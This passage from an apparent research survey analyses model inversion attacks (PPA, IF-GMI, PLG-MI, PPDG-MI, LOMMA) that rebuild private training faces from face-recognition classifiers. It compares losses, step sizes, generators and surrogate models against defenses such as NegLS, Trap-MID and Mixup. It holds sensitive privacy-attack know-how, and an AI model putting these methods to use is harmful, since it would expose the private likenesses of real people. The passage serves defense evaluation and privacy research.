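With α = −0.05 and 530 classes, the weight $q_c$ on the intended person is about 1.05, as in NegLS training. When the model is fully confident in that person, the gradient with respect to their raw score is therefore about 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would give zero.

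| Model's confidence in person 12 | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.05 |

Rearranging the formula makes the difference between the two losses clearer. If $\bar{o}$ is the average raw score over all classes, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = -\log p_c + \alpha\,(o_c - \bar{o})$$

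With a negative α, the second term falls as person 12's raw score rises above the average, at the same rate however confident the model already is. The loss has no minimum, so the search can always lower it further. At full confidence, the loss also pushes down the scores of all 529 other people equally and no longer concentrates on the closest lookalike. The LOMMA attack avoids saturation in a similar way, by working on the raw score directly.

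The choice of loss may matter most for an overconfident model. If the model gives an image of a stranger a probability of 99.99% and a private photograph 99.99999%, the two probabilities are almost the same, but the raw scores can still differ considerably. A loss that keeps rewarding higher raw scores can use that difference.

### Longer steps

PPA starts with a step size of 0.005 and reduces it after steps 30 and 40. With PPA's settings, Adam changes each of the 512 numbers in the code by at most the step size per step, so a number can change by at most 0.15 in the first 30 steps. Smith and colleagues started at 0.05 and reduced the step size after steps 20, 30 and 40, so a number can change by up to 1.0 in the first 20 steps.

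Attackers change the loss and step size to escape local optima, which are codes that every small change makes worse even though a much better face lies further away. If a defense creates many local optima, short steps leave the search trapped near its starting face. Longer steps can help it escape, but they can also make it skip past a good face.

Struppek and colleagues had seen the second problem. When they compared PPA's loss with cross-entropy on an undefended model, they ran cross-entropy with step sizes of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. It did best at 0.01 but was still 18 points behind standard PPA. In the comparison on ten people, they also tried 0.05 and 0.1. These larger steps sometimes helped when the starting face was poor, but many searches overshot and produced unrealistic images. They concluded that cross-entropy needs more careful tuning for each starting code.

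On another undefended model, Smith and colleagues found that cross-entropy with a step size of 0.05 did slightly better than standard PPA, scoring 86.1% against 82.3%. The two findings are compatible because PPA keeps only the best quarter of its images, so an attack can score well despite many failures if its successes are good. Reducing the step size earlier also gives the search more time to converge.

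### The results on FaceScrub

Smith and colleagues compared 13 ways of training a classifier. Eight were published defenses, and one was ordinary training. Another was Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Two were adversarial training at different strengths, which trains the model on images altered slightly to fool it. The last was AT-AT, which deliberately makes a model easy to fool. The changes to the attack barely affected AT-AT.

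They trained or obtained a model of each kind for two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, and two datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA. They ran standard PPA and two modified versions against each of the 52 models. Both modified versions took the longer steps, but one used cross-entropy and the other used negative smoothing. Each run targeted 100 people, and all three attacks used the same generator and target models. The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, excluding AT-AT.

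| Training | Test accuracy | Standard PPA | Cross-entropy, longer steps | Negative smoothing, longer steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 86.1% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 57.5% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 36.7% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 49.2% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 42.1% | 70.4% |
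| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 46.7% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 54.5% | 63.2% |

Negative smoothing with longer steps beat standard PPA in every row. The largest relative increase was against NegLS, where attack accuracy rose more than sixfold. The reconstructions were also closer to the private photographs in FaceNet's feature space. For NegLS, the average distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80, close to the 0.81 for the undefended model under standard PPA.

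The modified attacks used no knowledge of Trap-MID's trapdoors. In the Trap-MID model they attacked, the triggers made up only 0.7% of a blended image, compared with 2% in the standard setup, and had half of the weight in the training loss, compared with a fifth. Liu and Chen had found that changes of this kind almost completely stopped standard PPA on CelebA. On FaceScrub, however, the modified attack scored higher against this model than standard PPA did against the undefended one.

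The undefended model's score also rose, so each defense should be judged by the gap between its score and the undefended model's. Under standard PPA, NegLS appeared to lower attack accuracy by 72 points. With the best of the three attacks on each model, the gap is 28 points. Trap-MID's gap shrinks from 42 points to 10, and TL-DMI's from 67 to 51. RoLSS's gap hardly changes, from 35 points to 34, and RoLSS-SSF's stays at 48. Both RoLSS versions may have learned less about the faces, since their test accuracy is 6 and 7 points lower than the undefended model's. That could explain why their gaps didn't shrink more, even though RoLSS is supposed to work by weakening gradients.

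These gaps could still shrink a good deal, because the undefended model, at 96.9%, has almost no room to score higher and the defended models do. Smith and colleagues also used the same two modified attacks on every model rather than designing one for each defense.

Some of the increase on the undefended model may only make up for a weak baseline. When Struppek and colleagues introduced PPA, it scored 92.7% against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, 10 points more than in this comparison. A weak baseline cannot explain the NegLS result, because Struppek and colleagues also measured only 14.3% with standard PPA against their own NegLS model.

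### What each change contributes

Smith and colleagues changed the loss and step size together, so their results do not show the effect of either change alone compared with standard PPA. NegLS's designers tested the changes separately on their own model, where longer steps added 5 points and cross-entropy added 9. In Smith and colleagues' later experiment, the two together added 36 points on a similar model. The changes seem to help much more in combination, although the experiments used different models and different schedules for reducing the step size.

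One explanation is that each change removes a separate obstacle. Gradients on a NegLS model are unstable, so many short steps partly cancel out, even with a better loss. Longer steps with the Poincaré loss move the search further, but possibly toward the wrong kind of face. A full comparison would need to test every loss at every step size.

The effect of the loss is easier to isolate because both modified attacks use the same step size. On the ResNet-152 models in the table, replacing cross-entropy with negative smoothing added 30 points against BiDO, 28 against MIDRE and 23 against NegLS, but at most 13 against any other model. BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS are also the three defenses that Zhang, Lan and colleagues found to be unusually confident about strangers. Cross-entropy should stall early on such models, while the extra term in the negatively smoothed loss should keep the search going.

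The pattern is weaker elsewhere. With DenseNet-169 on FaceScrub, NegLS and MIDRE again gained the most, 36 and 31 points, but the weaker form of adversarial training gained nearly as much. With ResNet-152 on CelebA, the undefended model gained more than any of the three. Early saturation therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit of negative smoothing.

Smith and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image the gradient responds to, for two people at an early and a late step of standard PPA. On the NegLS model, the gradients visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time. The gradients therefore contained information about facial features that the attack failed to use. On the Trap-MID model, the gradients were sparse and looked much less like a face, yet a different loss and longer steps brought attack accuracy to 87.3%. These maps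 show only the gradients along the path of one search, so they cannot measure how much a model leaks.

### Where the changes fail

Neither modified attack is best against every model. Cross-entropy with longer steps lowered attack accuracy against BiDO from 75.4% to 57.5%, and against MIDRE from 45.6% to 42.1%. On DenseNet-169, it also lowered the score against the undefended FaceScrub model from 89.0% to 82.8%. A researcher who tried only this version might conclude that standard PPA was close to the best possible attack on BiDO, even though negative smoothing could add another 12 points.

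Results also vary by dataset. On FaceScrub, negative smoothing removed much of NegLS's protection on both architectures, with scores of 69.2% on ResNet-152 and 83.9% on DenseNet-169. On CelebA with ResNet-152, it raised the score only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while cross-entropy lowered it to 25.0%.

| ResNet-152 on CelebA | Standard PPA | Best of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 45.9% | 69.5% |
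| MID | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| MIDRE | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| NegLS | 34.0% | 35.9% |

Here the stronger attacks make NegLS look better. Its advantage over the undefended model grows from 12 points to 34 because attack scores rise by 24 points against the undefended model and hardly change against NegLS. But this result is for one model. On DenseNet-169, the advantage was only 6 points, with the best attack on CelebA scoring 61.1% against NegLS and 67.4% without a defense. MID offered no protection on ResNet-152, where the best attack scored higher against it than against the undefended model.

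PPA's designers ran the attack for 70 steps on CelebA, but Smith and colleagues ran it for only 50. Their standard PPA scored 45.9% against an undefended ResNet-152, while Struppek and colleagues had reported 80.6% for the same architecture. Some of the benefit of larger steps on CelebA may therefore come from making up for a search that was too short.

Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as its latent code. They tested it on the FaceScrub models with ResNet-152. Against NegLS, negative smoothing and longer steps raised attack accuracy from 8.7% to 53.2%. This combination added 3 percentage points against RoLSS and 6 against RoLSS-SSF. Against each of the other ten models, both modified versions did worse than the original. For example, negative smoothing lowered accuracy against the undefended model from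 97.6% to 90.8%, and cross-entropy lowered accuracy against BiDO from 93.5% to 45.7%.

A tenfold increase may be too much for IF-GMI, and Smith and colleagues suggest trying several smaller or larger increases. Still, changing the loss and step size helped against the NegLS model. Giving the attack more freedom to shape the image had not helped there, since unmodified IF-GMI did slightly worse than standard PPA.

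None of the three PPA versions works best against every model, so Smith and colleagues report the highest attack accuracy that any of them reaches against each model. A real attacker could not choose the best version this way, because measuring accuracy requires the evaluation classifier, which was trained on the private photographs. But a defense has to withstand whichever attack someone uses, so the highest accuracy is the better lower bound on how much the model exposes.

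Taking the highest of several scores slightly inflates the result through random variation, which matters for small increases but not for one of 59 points. Zhang, Lan and colleagues attacked another NegLS model, a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, three times and found a standard deviation of 3 points. The increase of 1.9 points in the table above is smaller than that, so it may be noise.

### The case of Mixup

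Mixup shows how easily a low score under a fixed attack can turn into a recommendation. It is a common technique for improving accuracy, and nobody designed it to protect privacy. For each training example, it blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If λ is 0.7, the model trains on an image that is 70% person 12 and 30% person 40, and learns to assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For each blend, training draws a new λ from a Beta(a, a) distribution, where a is the mixing strength. One image dominates most blends when a is low, and the blends become more even as a increases.

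In November 2026, Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommended Mixup as a defense that avoids false certainty. With a mixing strength of 2.5, it lowered PPA's attack accuracy against a FaceScrub classifier from 85.9% to 10.9%, while test accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Mean confidence on strangers was 0.27, below the undefended model's 0.42. They tested two datasets and two architectures with PPA and with PPDG, a related attack that also retrains the generator during the attack. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, and it required no extra data or changes to the architecture.

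Ordinary label smoothing, which also softens the labels but does not blend images, gave no protection. Attack accuracy was 86.3%, so soft labels alone cannot explain why Mixup worked. Mixup also made the model's internal features less alike for photographs of the same person and more alike for photographs of different people. During the attack, gradients were smaller than on the undefended model, and the reconstructions stayed further from the private photographs.

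Both attacks used the default Poincaré loss. A month earlier, Smith and colleagues had reported what happens to Mixup models when the attack's loss and step size change. The last column of the table gives the highest score that any of the three PPA versions reached against the undefended model of the same kind.

| Mixup model | Standard PPA | Cross-entropy, longer steps | Negative smoothing, longer steps | Undefended, best of three |
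|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 48.8% | 90.6% | 87.1% | 96.9% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | 44.8% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 25.6% | 66.8% | 62.9% | 69.5% |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | 42.8% | 72.8% | 69.5% | 67.4% |

With the best attack on each model, Mixup's advantage was at most 8 points in the first three rows. In the last row, the best attack on the Mixup model scored higher than the best attack on the undefended one. The original IF-GMI did not need the changes and scored 76.1% against the first model.

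Cross-entropy did better than negative smoothing on all four Mixup models, which fits the early saturation explanation. When a model stays unsure about strangers, cross-entropy keeps a usable gradient for longer, so a term that only matters at high confidence helps the search little. This uncertainty makes Mixup attractive for recognizing strangers, but it may also make the model easier to attack with the simplest loss.

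These results do not directly refute the recommendation, because Smith and colleagues used a mixing strength of 0.4. At that strength, the fainter image contributes 16% of a blend on average, compared with 33% at a strength of 2.5. Stronger mixing may remove details about individual faces that weaker mixing preserves. Standard PPA scored much lower against the model with stronger mixing (10.9% compared with 48.8%), although the two groups trained their models separately.

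But standard PPA had done just as badly against NegLS until its loss and step size were changed. The small gradients that Zhang, Lan and colleagues observed could likewise mean that the Poincaré loss is a poor fit for Mixup models. Neither group reports testing a model with a mixing strength of 2.5 against IF-GMI, or against an attack that uses cross-entropy or negative smoothing with longer steps.

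## Stronger image generators

An attack that searches through a generator can only return images that the generator can produce. Let s(x) measure how closely an image x resembles person 12, and let ẑ be the code at which the search ends. Then

$$s(G(\hat z)) \;\le\; \max_{z}\, s(G(z)) \;\le\; \max_{x}\, s(x)$$

The first gap arises when the search fails, and a better loss or step size can narrow it. The second gap comes from the generator. If the generator cannot produce a face that looks like person 12, the search cannot find one, whatever loss it uses.

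A useful generator can draw the right face and makes it easy to find, so being able to draw more images does not automatically make a generator better. Searching over raw pixels removes the second gap completely, but it scored 0% against three deep networks because almost none of the images it could produce looked like a face.

StyleGAN2 can generate the same faces whether or not the target model is defended. When Smith and colleagues changed PPA's loss and step size, it scored 96.9% against an undefended FaceScrub model, so StyleGAN2 must be able to generate recognizable likenesses of nearly everyone they attacked. Standard PPA scored 10.5% against a NegLS model trained on the same people, and missing faces in the generator cannot explain that low score. A stronger generator can still help against a defended model, mainly by giving the search more ways to reach faces that StyleGAN2 can already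 generate.

Attackers have strengthened the generator in four main ways. None of the four is tailored to a particular defense, so all are fixed attacks.

| Attack | Generator | What is new | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI (2021) | GAN trained on public images | The target model labels the training images | A new GAN for every target model |
| PLG-MI (2023) | Conditional GAN trained on public images | The target model sorts the images by private class and guides the training | A new GAN for every target model |
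| IF-GMI (2024) | Existing StyleGAN2 | The search adjusts features inside the generator | A further search at each of several layers |
| PPDG-MI (2024) | Existing StyleGAN2 | The attacker fine-tunes the generator on the attack's own reconstructions | Fine-tuning during the attack |

### Training the generator with the target model

When GMI trains its GAN, it uses the target model only to keep the generated faces varied. KED-MI makes more use of the target model by running the public photographs through it and recording the probability it gives to each private class. A stranger's photograph might get 30% for person 12 and 20% for person 40. KED-MI's discriminator learns to predict these probabilities as well as to tell real images from generated ones, which steers the generator toward the features that the target model uses to tell people apart. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and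 colleagues, 2024) explains that KED-MI then searches for a distribution of codes for each person instead of a single code.

The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) explains that such labels help because the target model was trained on the private photographs, so its predictions on public images carry some information about the private ones.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, identified two weaknesses in KED-MI. The labels influence the generator only indirectly, through the discriminator. All the private classes also share one space of codes, so a search for person 12 can pick up other people's features on the way. Their attack, PLG-MI, gives each person a separate space:

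1. **Sorting the public images.** The target model scores every public image for every private class. For each class, the attacker keeps the n images with the highest scores and gives them that class as a *pseudo-label*. If person 12 is a young white man with blond hair, most of the images labeled 12 will show white people with blond hair.
2. **Training the generator.** The attacker trains a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class k as well as a code z, on the labeled images.
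3. **Searching.** To reconstruct person 12, the attacker fixes the class at 12 and adjusts only the code. At each step, the target model scores several randomly altered copies of the image, and the attacker adds up the losses.

The training loss for the generator also includes the target model T directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{z,k}\Big[-D\big(G(z,k),k\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}\big(T(A(G(z,k))),k\big)\Big]$$

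The first term rewards images that the discriminator D accepts as real pictures of class k. The second rewards images that the target model assigns to class k after random changes A, such as cropping, rotation and shifts in color. The weight β balances the two.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a max-margin loss, both in training and in the search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MM}} = -\,o_c + \max_{j\neq c}\, o_j$$

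Max-margin loss is the highest raw score the model gives any other person minus the score it gives the intended person. Its gradient is −1 for the intended person's score, +1 for the highest other score and 0 for the rest, however confident the model is. The search therefore does not stall at high confidence as it can with cross-entropy.

PLG-MI changes both the generator and the loss, so its results against defended models do not show which change mattered. Liu and Chen credited the loss for PLG-MI's success against NegLS. IF-GMI also uses a stronger generator but later failed against a NegLS model, which supports their explanation.

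A defense can interfere with a generator that is trained with the target model's help. PLG-MI trains its generator to produce images that the target assigns to the right class, and a Trap-MID trigger is enough to get an image assigned to that class. The generator may therefore learn to add a class's trigger to every face it generates for that class. This would help explain why most of PLG-MI's reconstructions from Trap-MID models seemed to contain triggers. An overconfident model could cause a different problem for KED-MI, because labels close to 0 or 1 reveal little about how much a face resembles each person.

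### Adjusting features inside the generator

Qiu and colleagues designed IF-GMI around StyleGAN2, which builds an image in a series of blocks. The early blocks determine the pose, the shape of the face and the general hairstyle. Later blocks have more influence on details, such as whether the eyes are open. PPA adjusts only the code, and the blocks compute everything else from it. IF-GMI also adjusts the *intermediate features*, the numbers that one block passes to the next.

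The attack begins much as PPA does, by choosing promising starting codes and optimizing them. It then runs the generator's first block to produce features. For a fixed number of steps, the remaining blocks turn the features and code into an image, the target model scores the image, and Adam updates the features and code. The attack then passes the result through the next block and repeats the process for each chosen block.

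At each block i, the features must stay close to their starting values:

$$\lVert f_i - f_i^{0} \rVert_1 \le r_i$$

Here $f_i^{0}$ is the starting value, and the left side adds up the absolute changes in all the features. The attacker sets the radius $r_i$ separately for each block, and a similar limit applies to the code. The search can combine features in ways that no single code would produce, but without these limits it could drift away from realistic faces, the problem that ruins a search over pixels.

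Smith and colleagues ran PPA and unmodified IF-GMI on the same ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. The last two columns give the average distance to the private photographs in FaceNet's feature space, where a lower number means a closer match.

| Training | PPA | IF-GMI | Distance, PPA | Distance, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 97.6% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| MID | 39.1% | 38.0% | 0.95 | 1.01 |
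| BiDO | 75.4% | 93.5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 38.3% | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 51.2% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 34.0% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 77.4% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 63.3% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 8.7% | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 76.1% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 89.9% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 67.7% | 0.85 | 0.79 |

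MIDRE lost the most protection. Its advantage over the undefended model fell from 37 points under PPA to 20 under IF-GMI. BiDO's advantage was already small and shrank to 4 points.

The stronger attack instead made MID, NegLS and both versions of RoLSS look more effective. Attack accuracy rose by 15 points on the undefended model but by at most 4 on any of these four. NegLS's advantage over the undefended model grew from 72 points to 89. A researcher who upgraded only the generator would conclude that NegLS was even better than its designers had reported, although a different loss and longer steps remove much of the same model's protection.

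Trap-MID's result is odd because attack accuracy rose by 23 points while the average distance stayed the same. Top-5 accuracy rose much less, from 67.6% to 76.2%. IF-GMI apparently produced a larger number of clear successes but also more faces far from the right person. Searches that end on a trigger would produce such failures, though Smith and colleagues did not check the reconstructions for triggers.

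IF-GMI and PPA can reach different images, but IF-GMI also runs a further search at each block, so part of its gain may come from the extra steps. Giving PPA an equally long search would separate the two effects.

### A better generator or a better loss

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested IF-GMI on FaceScrub and CelebA models with several architectures. Many of these models reappear in Smith and colleagues' work with the same test accuracy and PPA score. Results for those models allow a wider comparison between changing the generator and changing the loss and step size.

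The first number in each cell below is the highest score among the three PPA versions, two of which use a different loss and longer steps. The second is the score for unmodified IF-GMI.

| Training | ResNet-152, FaceScrub | DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | ResNet-152, CelebA | DenseNet-169, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.9% / 97.6% | 97.8% / 98.3% | 69.5% / 79.3% | 67.4% / 82.0% |
| MID | 59.0% / 38.0% | 85.0% / 62.1% | 78.1% / 72.8% | 64.8% / 57.7% |
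| BiDO | 87.6% / 93.5% | 84.3% / 87.2% | 52.1% / 59.7% | 16.1% / 19.9% |
| TL-DMI | 45.9% / 38.3% | 67.4% / 62.7% | 51.3% / 66.1% | 37.7% / 47.4% |
| Trap-MID | 87.3% / 63.3% | 84.3% / 70.7% | 30.2% / 16.8% | 27.3% / 41.2% |
| NegLS | 69.2% / 8.7% | 83.9% / 44.8% | 35.9% / 55.4% | 61.1% / 81.9% |

The two undefended ResNet-152 models trained on CelebA are different models. The CelebA runs also covered different numbers of people, 75 for IF-GMI and 100 for the modified versions of PPA, so small differences between the CelebA results mean little.

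BiDO and MID are the only defenses for which the same attack was stronger on every model. IF-GMI was stronger than the best version of PPA on all four BiDO models, by 3 to 8 points, and weaker on all four MID models, by 5 to 23 points. TL-DMI and NegLS were more vulnerable to a change of loss and step size on FaceScrub, but more vulnerable to IF-GMI on CelebA. Trap-MID was more vulnerable to the changed loss on three of its four models.

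NegLS does not resist better generators in general. Torp and colleagues confirmed its resistance on a separately trained ResNet-152 model for FaceScrub, where attack accuracy went from 16.0% with PPA to 14.7% with IF-GMI. In the other five combinations of dataset and architecture they tested, IF-GMI added 21 to 29 percentage points. On DenseNet-169 with CelebA, IF-GMI scored almost the same with NegLS as without a defense. On the smaller ResNet-18, it scored 93.2% with NegLS and 98.3% without a defense for FaceScrub, but for CelebA it scored higher with NegLS (95.3%) than without a defense (91.3%).

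One possible reason for the exception is that IF-GMI starts from the faces found by the ordinary search and can move only a limited distance from them. PPA's reconstructions were further from the private photographs on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 model trained with NegLS than on any other NegLS model, so IF-GMI may have been refining the wrong faces. Starting distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because PPA got closer to the right faces on the ResNet-152 model trained with MID, and IF-GMI brought no gain there either.

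The results also suggest that false certainty may not be the whole explanation. BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS all make a model overconfident about strangers, yet on ResNet-152 with FaceScrub, IF-GMI made large gains against the first two and none against NegLS. If early saturation were the only obstacle, IF-GMI's gains should have been more similar across the three. NegLS also makes successive gradients point in conflicting directions, which a different loss can correct but more adjustable features would not.

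As with the longer steps, IF-GMI's gains on CelebA may be partly due to a weak baseline. Its 79.3% against the undefended ResNet-152 model only roughly matches what PPA's designers had reported for that architecture, so a longer PPA search might have closed much of the gap without changing the generator.

The effect of RoLSS depends even more on the architecture. On ResNet-18 with FaceScrub, it did not reduce test accuracy but gave almost no protection: IF-GMI scored 97.9%, compared with 98.3% on the undefended model. On ResNet-152, it cut IF-GMI's score from 98.7% to 52.2%, but test accuracy fell by 7 points.

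TL-DMI kept a large advantage on FaceScrub even when the attacker could choose between a better generator and a better loss. But on the CelebA ResNet-152 model, IF-GMI raised attack accuracy from 28.1% to 66.1%. Torp and colleagues also tested a TL-DMI model that limited IF-GMI to 25.8% attack accuracy on the same dataset and architecture, but that model's test accuracy was only 68.8%, compared with 83.8% without a defense.

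### Fine-tuning on the attack's own results

PPDG-MI (PPDG) comes from a group led by Xiong Peng, who also led the work on BiDO. The attacker first runs a search like PPA's, then fine-tunes StyleGAN2 on the best reconstructions as if they were private photographs. The fine-tuned generator is more likely to produce similar faces, and the attacker searches again.

Fine-tuning should work well if the first reconstructions resemble the right person. If they show someone else, it could make that face easier to find. Two groups have tested PPDG on defended ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. The table gives attack accuracy for PPA, then for PPDG. The two columns describe separately trained models.

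| Training | Torp and colleagues | Zhang, Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% → 90.2% | 85.9% → 87.3% |
| BiDO | 78.0% → 79.9% | 49.4% → 50.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 42.5% | 70.4% → 76.0% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% → 45.6% | |
| MID | 39.1% → 34.3% | |
| MIDRE | | 23.3% → 24.3% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% → 14.2% | 25.9% → 30.1% |
| NegLS | 16.0% → 10.5% | 16.0% → 19.4% |
| Mixup | | 10.9% → 12.3% |

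Torp and colleagues' results mostly fit the idea that PPDG amplifies whatever the first search finds. PPDG scored slightly higher than PPA on the undefended and BiDO models, where PPA had already done well, and lower on the TL-DMI and NegLS models. The DenseNet-169 results fit less well, because PPDG gained about 3 points against both TL-DMI and NegLS and lost 6 against MID, although PPA had scored 59.5% there.

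Zhang, Lan and colleagues found small gains even where PPA had done badly, including against NegLS. Since the two groups got opposite results for NegLS and TL-DMI, details of the models or the attack settings probably matter as much as the method. The smallest gains may also be noise, because on the undefended, MIDRE and Mixup models, PPDG added less than one standard deviation of PPA's score over three runs.

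PPDG did better on CelebA. Its largest gain was against BiDO on DenseNet-121, from 49.4% to 61.3%. It gained 5.5 points on the undefended DenseNet-121, so BiDO's measured advantage fell from 16 points to 9. PPDG gained 9 points against MIDRE on the same architecture, but only 3 against NegLS.

Neither group found gains from PPDG on FaceScrub close to IF-GMI's gains against BiDO, MIDRE or TL-DMI. Both kept StyleGAN2 as the underlying generator, so their results do not show how these defenses would fare against another kind, such as a diffusion model.

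### When the public images do not match

Any generator trained on public photographs is limited by how closely those photographs match the private ones. Many early experiments made this easy for the attacker by splitting one collection in two, with some people in the public half and others in the private half, so both halves shared the same style, cropping and quality.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of a worse match. They used generators trained on three public datasets to attack an undefended VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA.

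| Attack | Public images from CelebA | From FFHQ | From FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| KED-MI | 63% | 34% | 5% |
| PLG-MI | 97% | 89% | 55% |

PLG-MI held up much better than the older attacks, but even its score fell by 42 points with images from FaceScrub. Results for another architecture were similar. Missing faces may not explain all of the loss, because some generators also produced worse images. GMI's FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 43 to 150 when FaceScrub replaced CelebA, while PLG-MI's rose only from 19 to 28.

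Qiu and colleagues argue that a GAN trained for one target model and one public dataset fits them too closely to work well elsewhere. Their attack, IF-GMI, therefore keeps the general-purpose StyleGAN2 and adjusts its features during the search to make up for the generator's mismatch with the target.

A poor match between the generator's training images and the target model's private data can also make a defense look better than it is. In Liu and Chen's tests, switching from CelebA to FFHQ images reduced the success of their informed attack, PLG-MI+, by 9 points against an undefended model but by 52 points against Trap-MID. A defended model may give the search a weaker signal, so the attack depends more on a generator that already tends to produce faces like those in the private data.

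Smith and colleagues obtained all their PPA and IF-GMI scores using a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, although the private photographs came from FaceScrub or CelebA. An attacker who gathered public photographs closer in style to the private ones might therefore do better, particularly against the defended models.

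## Surrogate models trained to imitate the target

A search that follows one model's gradients can produce a realistic face that only that model identifies as person 12. The target's weights reflect accidents of training as well as person 12's features, and the search can exploit either to raise the score. A second model trained on the same photographs would share only some of these accidents, so it could expose many of the false matches. The attacker doesn't have the private photographs, but can train a *surrogate model* on the target's outputs for other images. Attackers who have the target's weights use surrogates to check the matches it produces, while attackers without the weights search with surrogates instead.

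### Faces that fit only one model

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), measured how often a reconstruction fits only the target model. They ran KED-MI against IR152, a 152-layer network trained on CelebA, and passed 1,500 reconstructions through a VGG16 network trained on the same people. For 26.7% of the images, the identity loss was low on the target but high on VGG16. They call this *MI overfitting* because the image fits the noise in a fixed model, much as an overfitted model fits the noise in its training data.

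The LOMMA attack (logit maximization and model augmentation) changes the loss and adds surrogate models. An attacker can apply both changes to an existing attack such as GMI or KED-MI.

The new loss works on the raw score, or logit. Let h be the target's features in the layer just before the scores, and let $w_c$ be the weights that turn them into the raw score for class c, so that $o_c = h^{\top}w_c$. Cross-entropy falls when $o_c$ rises, but it also falls when the other people's scores drop. Nguyen and colleagues argue that lowering the other scores helps to tell people apart but does little to bring the image closer to the private photographs. Their loss therefore leaves the other scores out:

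$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\log\big(h^{\top}w_c\big) + \lambda\,\lVert h - h_{\text{reg}}\rVert_2^2$$

The gradient of the first term with respect to the raw score is $-1/o_c$. At a raw score of 20 it is −0.05, whether the model's confidence is 50% or 99.99%, so this loss avoids early saturation, as PLG-MI's does. (The logarithm requires a positive raw score.)

The second term pulls the features toward a typical value, $h_{\text{reg}}$, which stops the search from raising the score just by making all the features larger. To estimate that value, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,000 public images through the target, computed the mean and variance of the features, and drew $h_{\text{reg}}$ from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The regularization matters less than the raw score. With KED-MI on IR152, attack accuracy was 80.5% with cross-entropy, 90.3% with the new loss and λ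 = 0, and 92.5% with λ = 1. At λ = 10 it fell to 85.8%.

### Students beside the target

LOMMA's surrogates are *students*, networks that learn by *distillation*. The attacker runs public photographs through the target and trains each student to give the same outputs. The students have different architectures from the target, so they are less likely to share its quirks. During the search, the attacker averages the identity loss over the target T and N students $S_i$:

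$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}(x,c) = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}\big(T(x),c\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}\big(S_i(x),c\big)\Big]$$

An image now has to score well on all the networks to reach a low loss. The full attack uses the logit loss for each network but keeps only one regularizing term, on the target's features.

Nguyen and colleagues normally used three students from the EfficientNet family. Adding these students without the new loss raised KED-MI's attack accuracy on IR152 by 4 points, and using three DenseNets instead raised it by 9 points. With the students, a KED-MI attack on 300 people took 0.60 hours on one graphics processor, up from 0.35, not counting the time to train the students.

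The next table separates the effect of the loss from that of the students. The private photographs come from CelebA, as do the public ones in every row but the fourth.

| Target model and attack | Original attack | New loss only | Students only | Both (LOMMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152, KED-MI | 80.5% | 92.5% | 84.7% | 92.9% |
| IR152, GMI | 30.6% | 78.5% | 61.2% | 82.4% |
| face.evoLVe, GMI | 27.1% | 61.7% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
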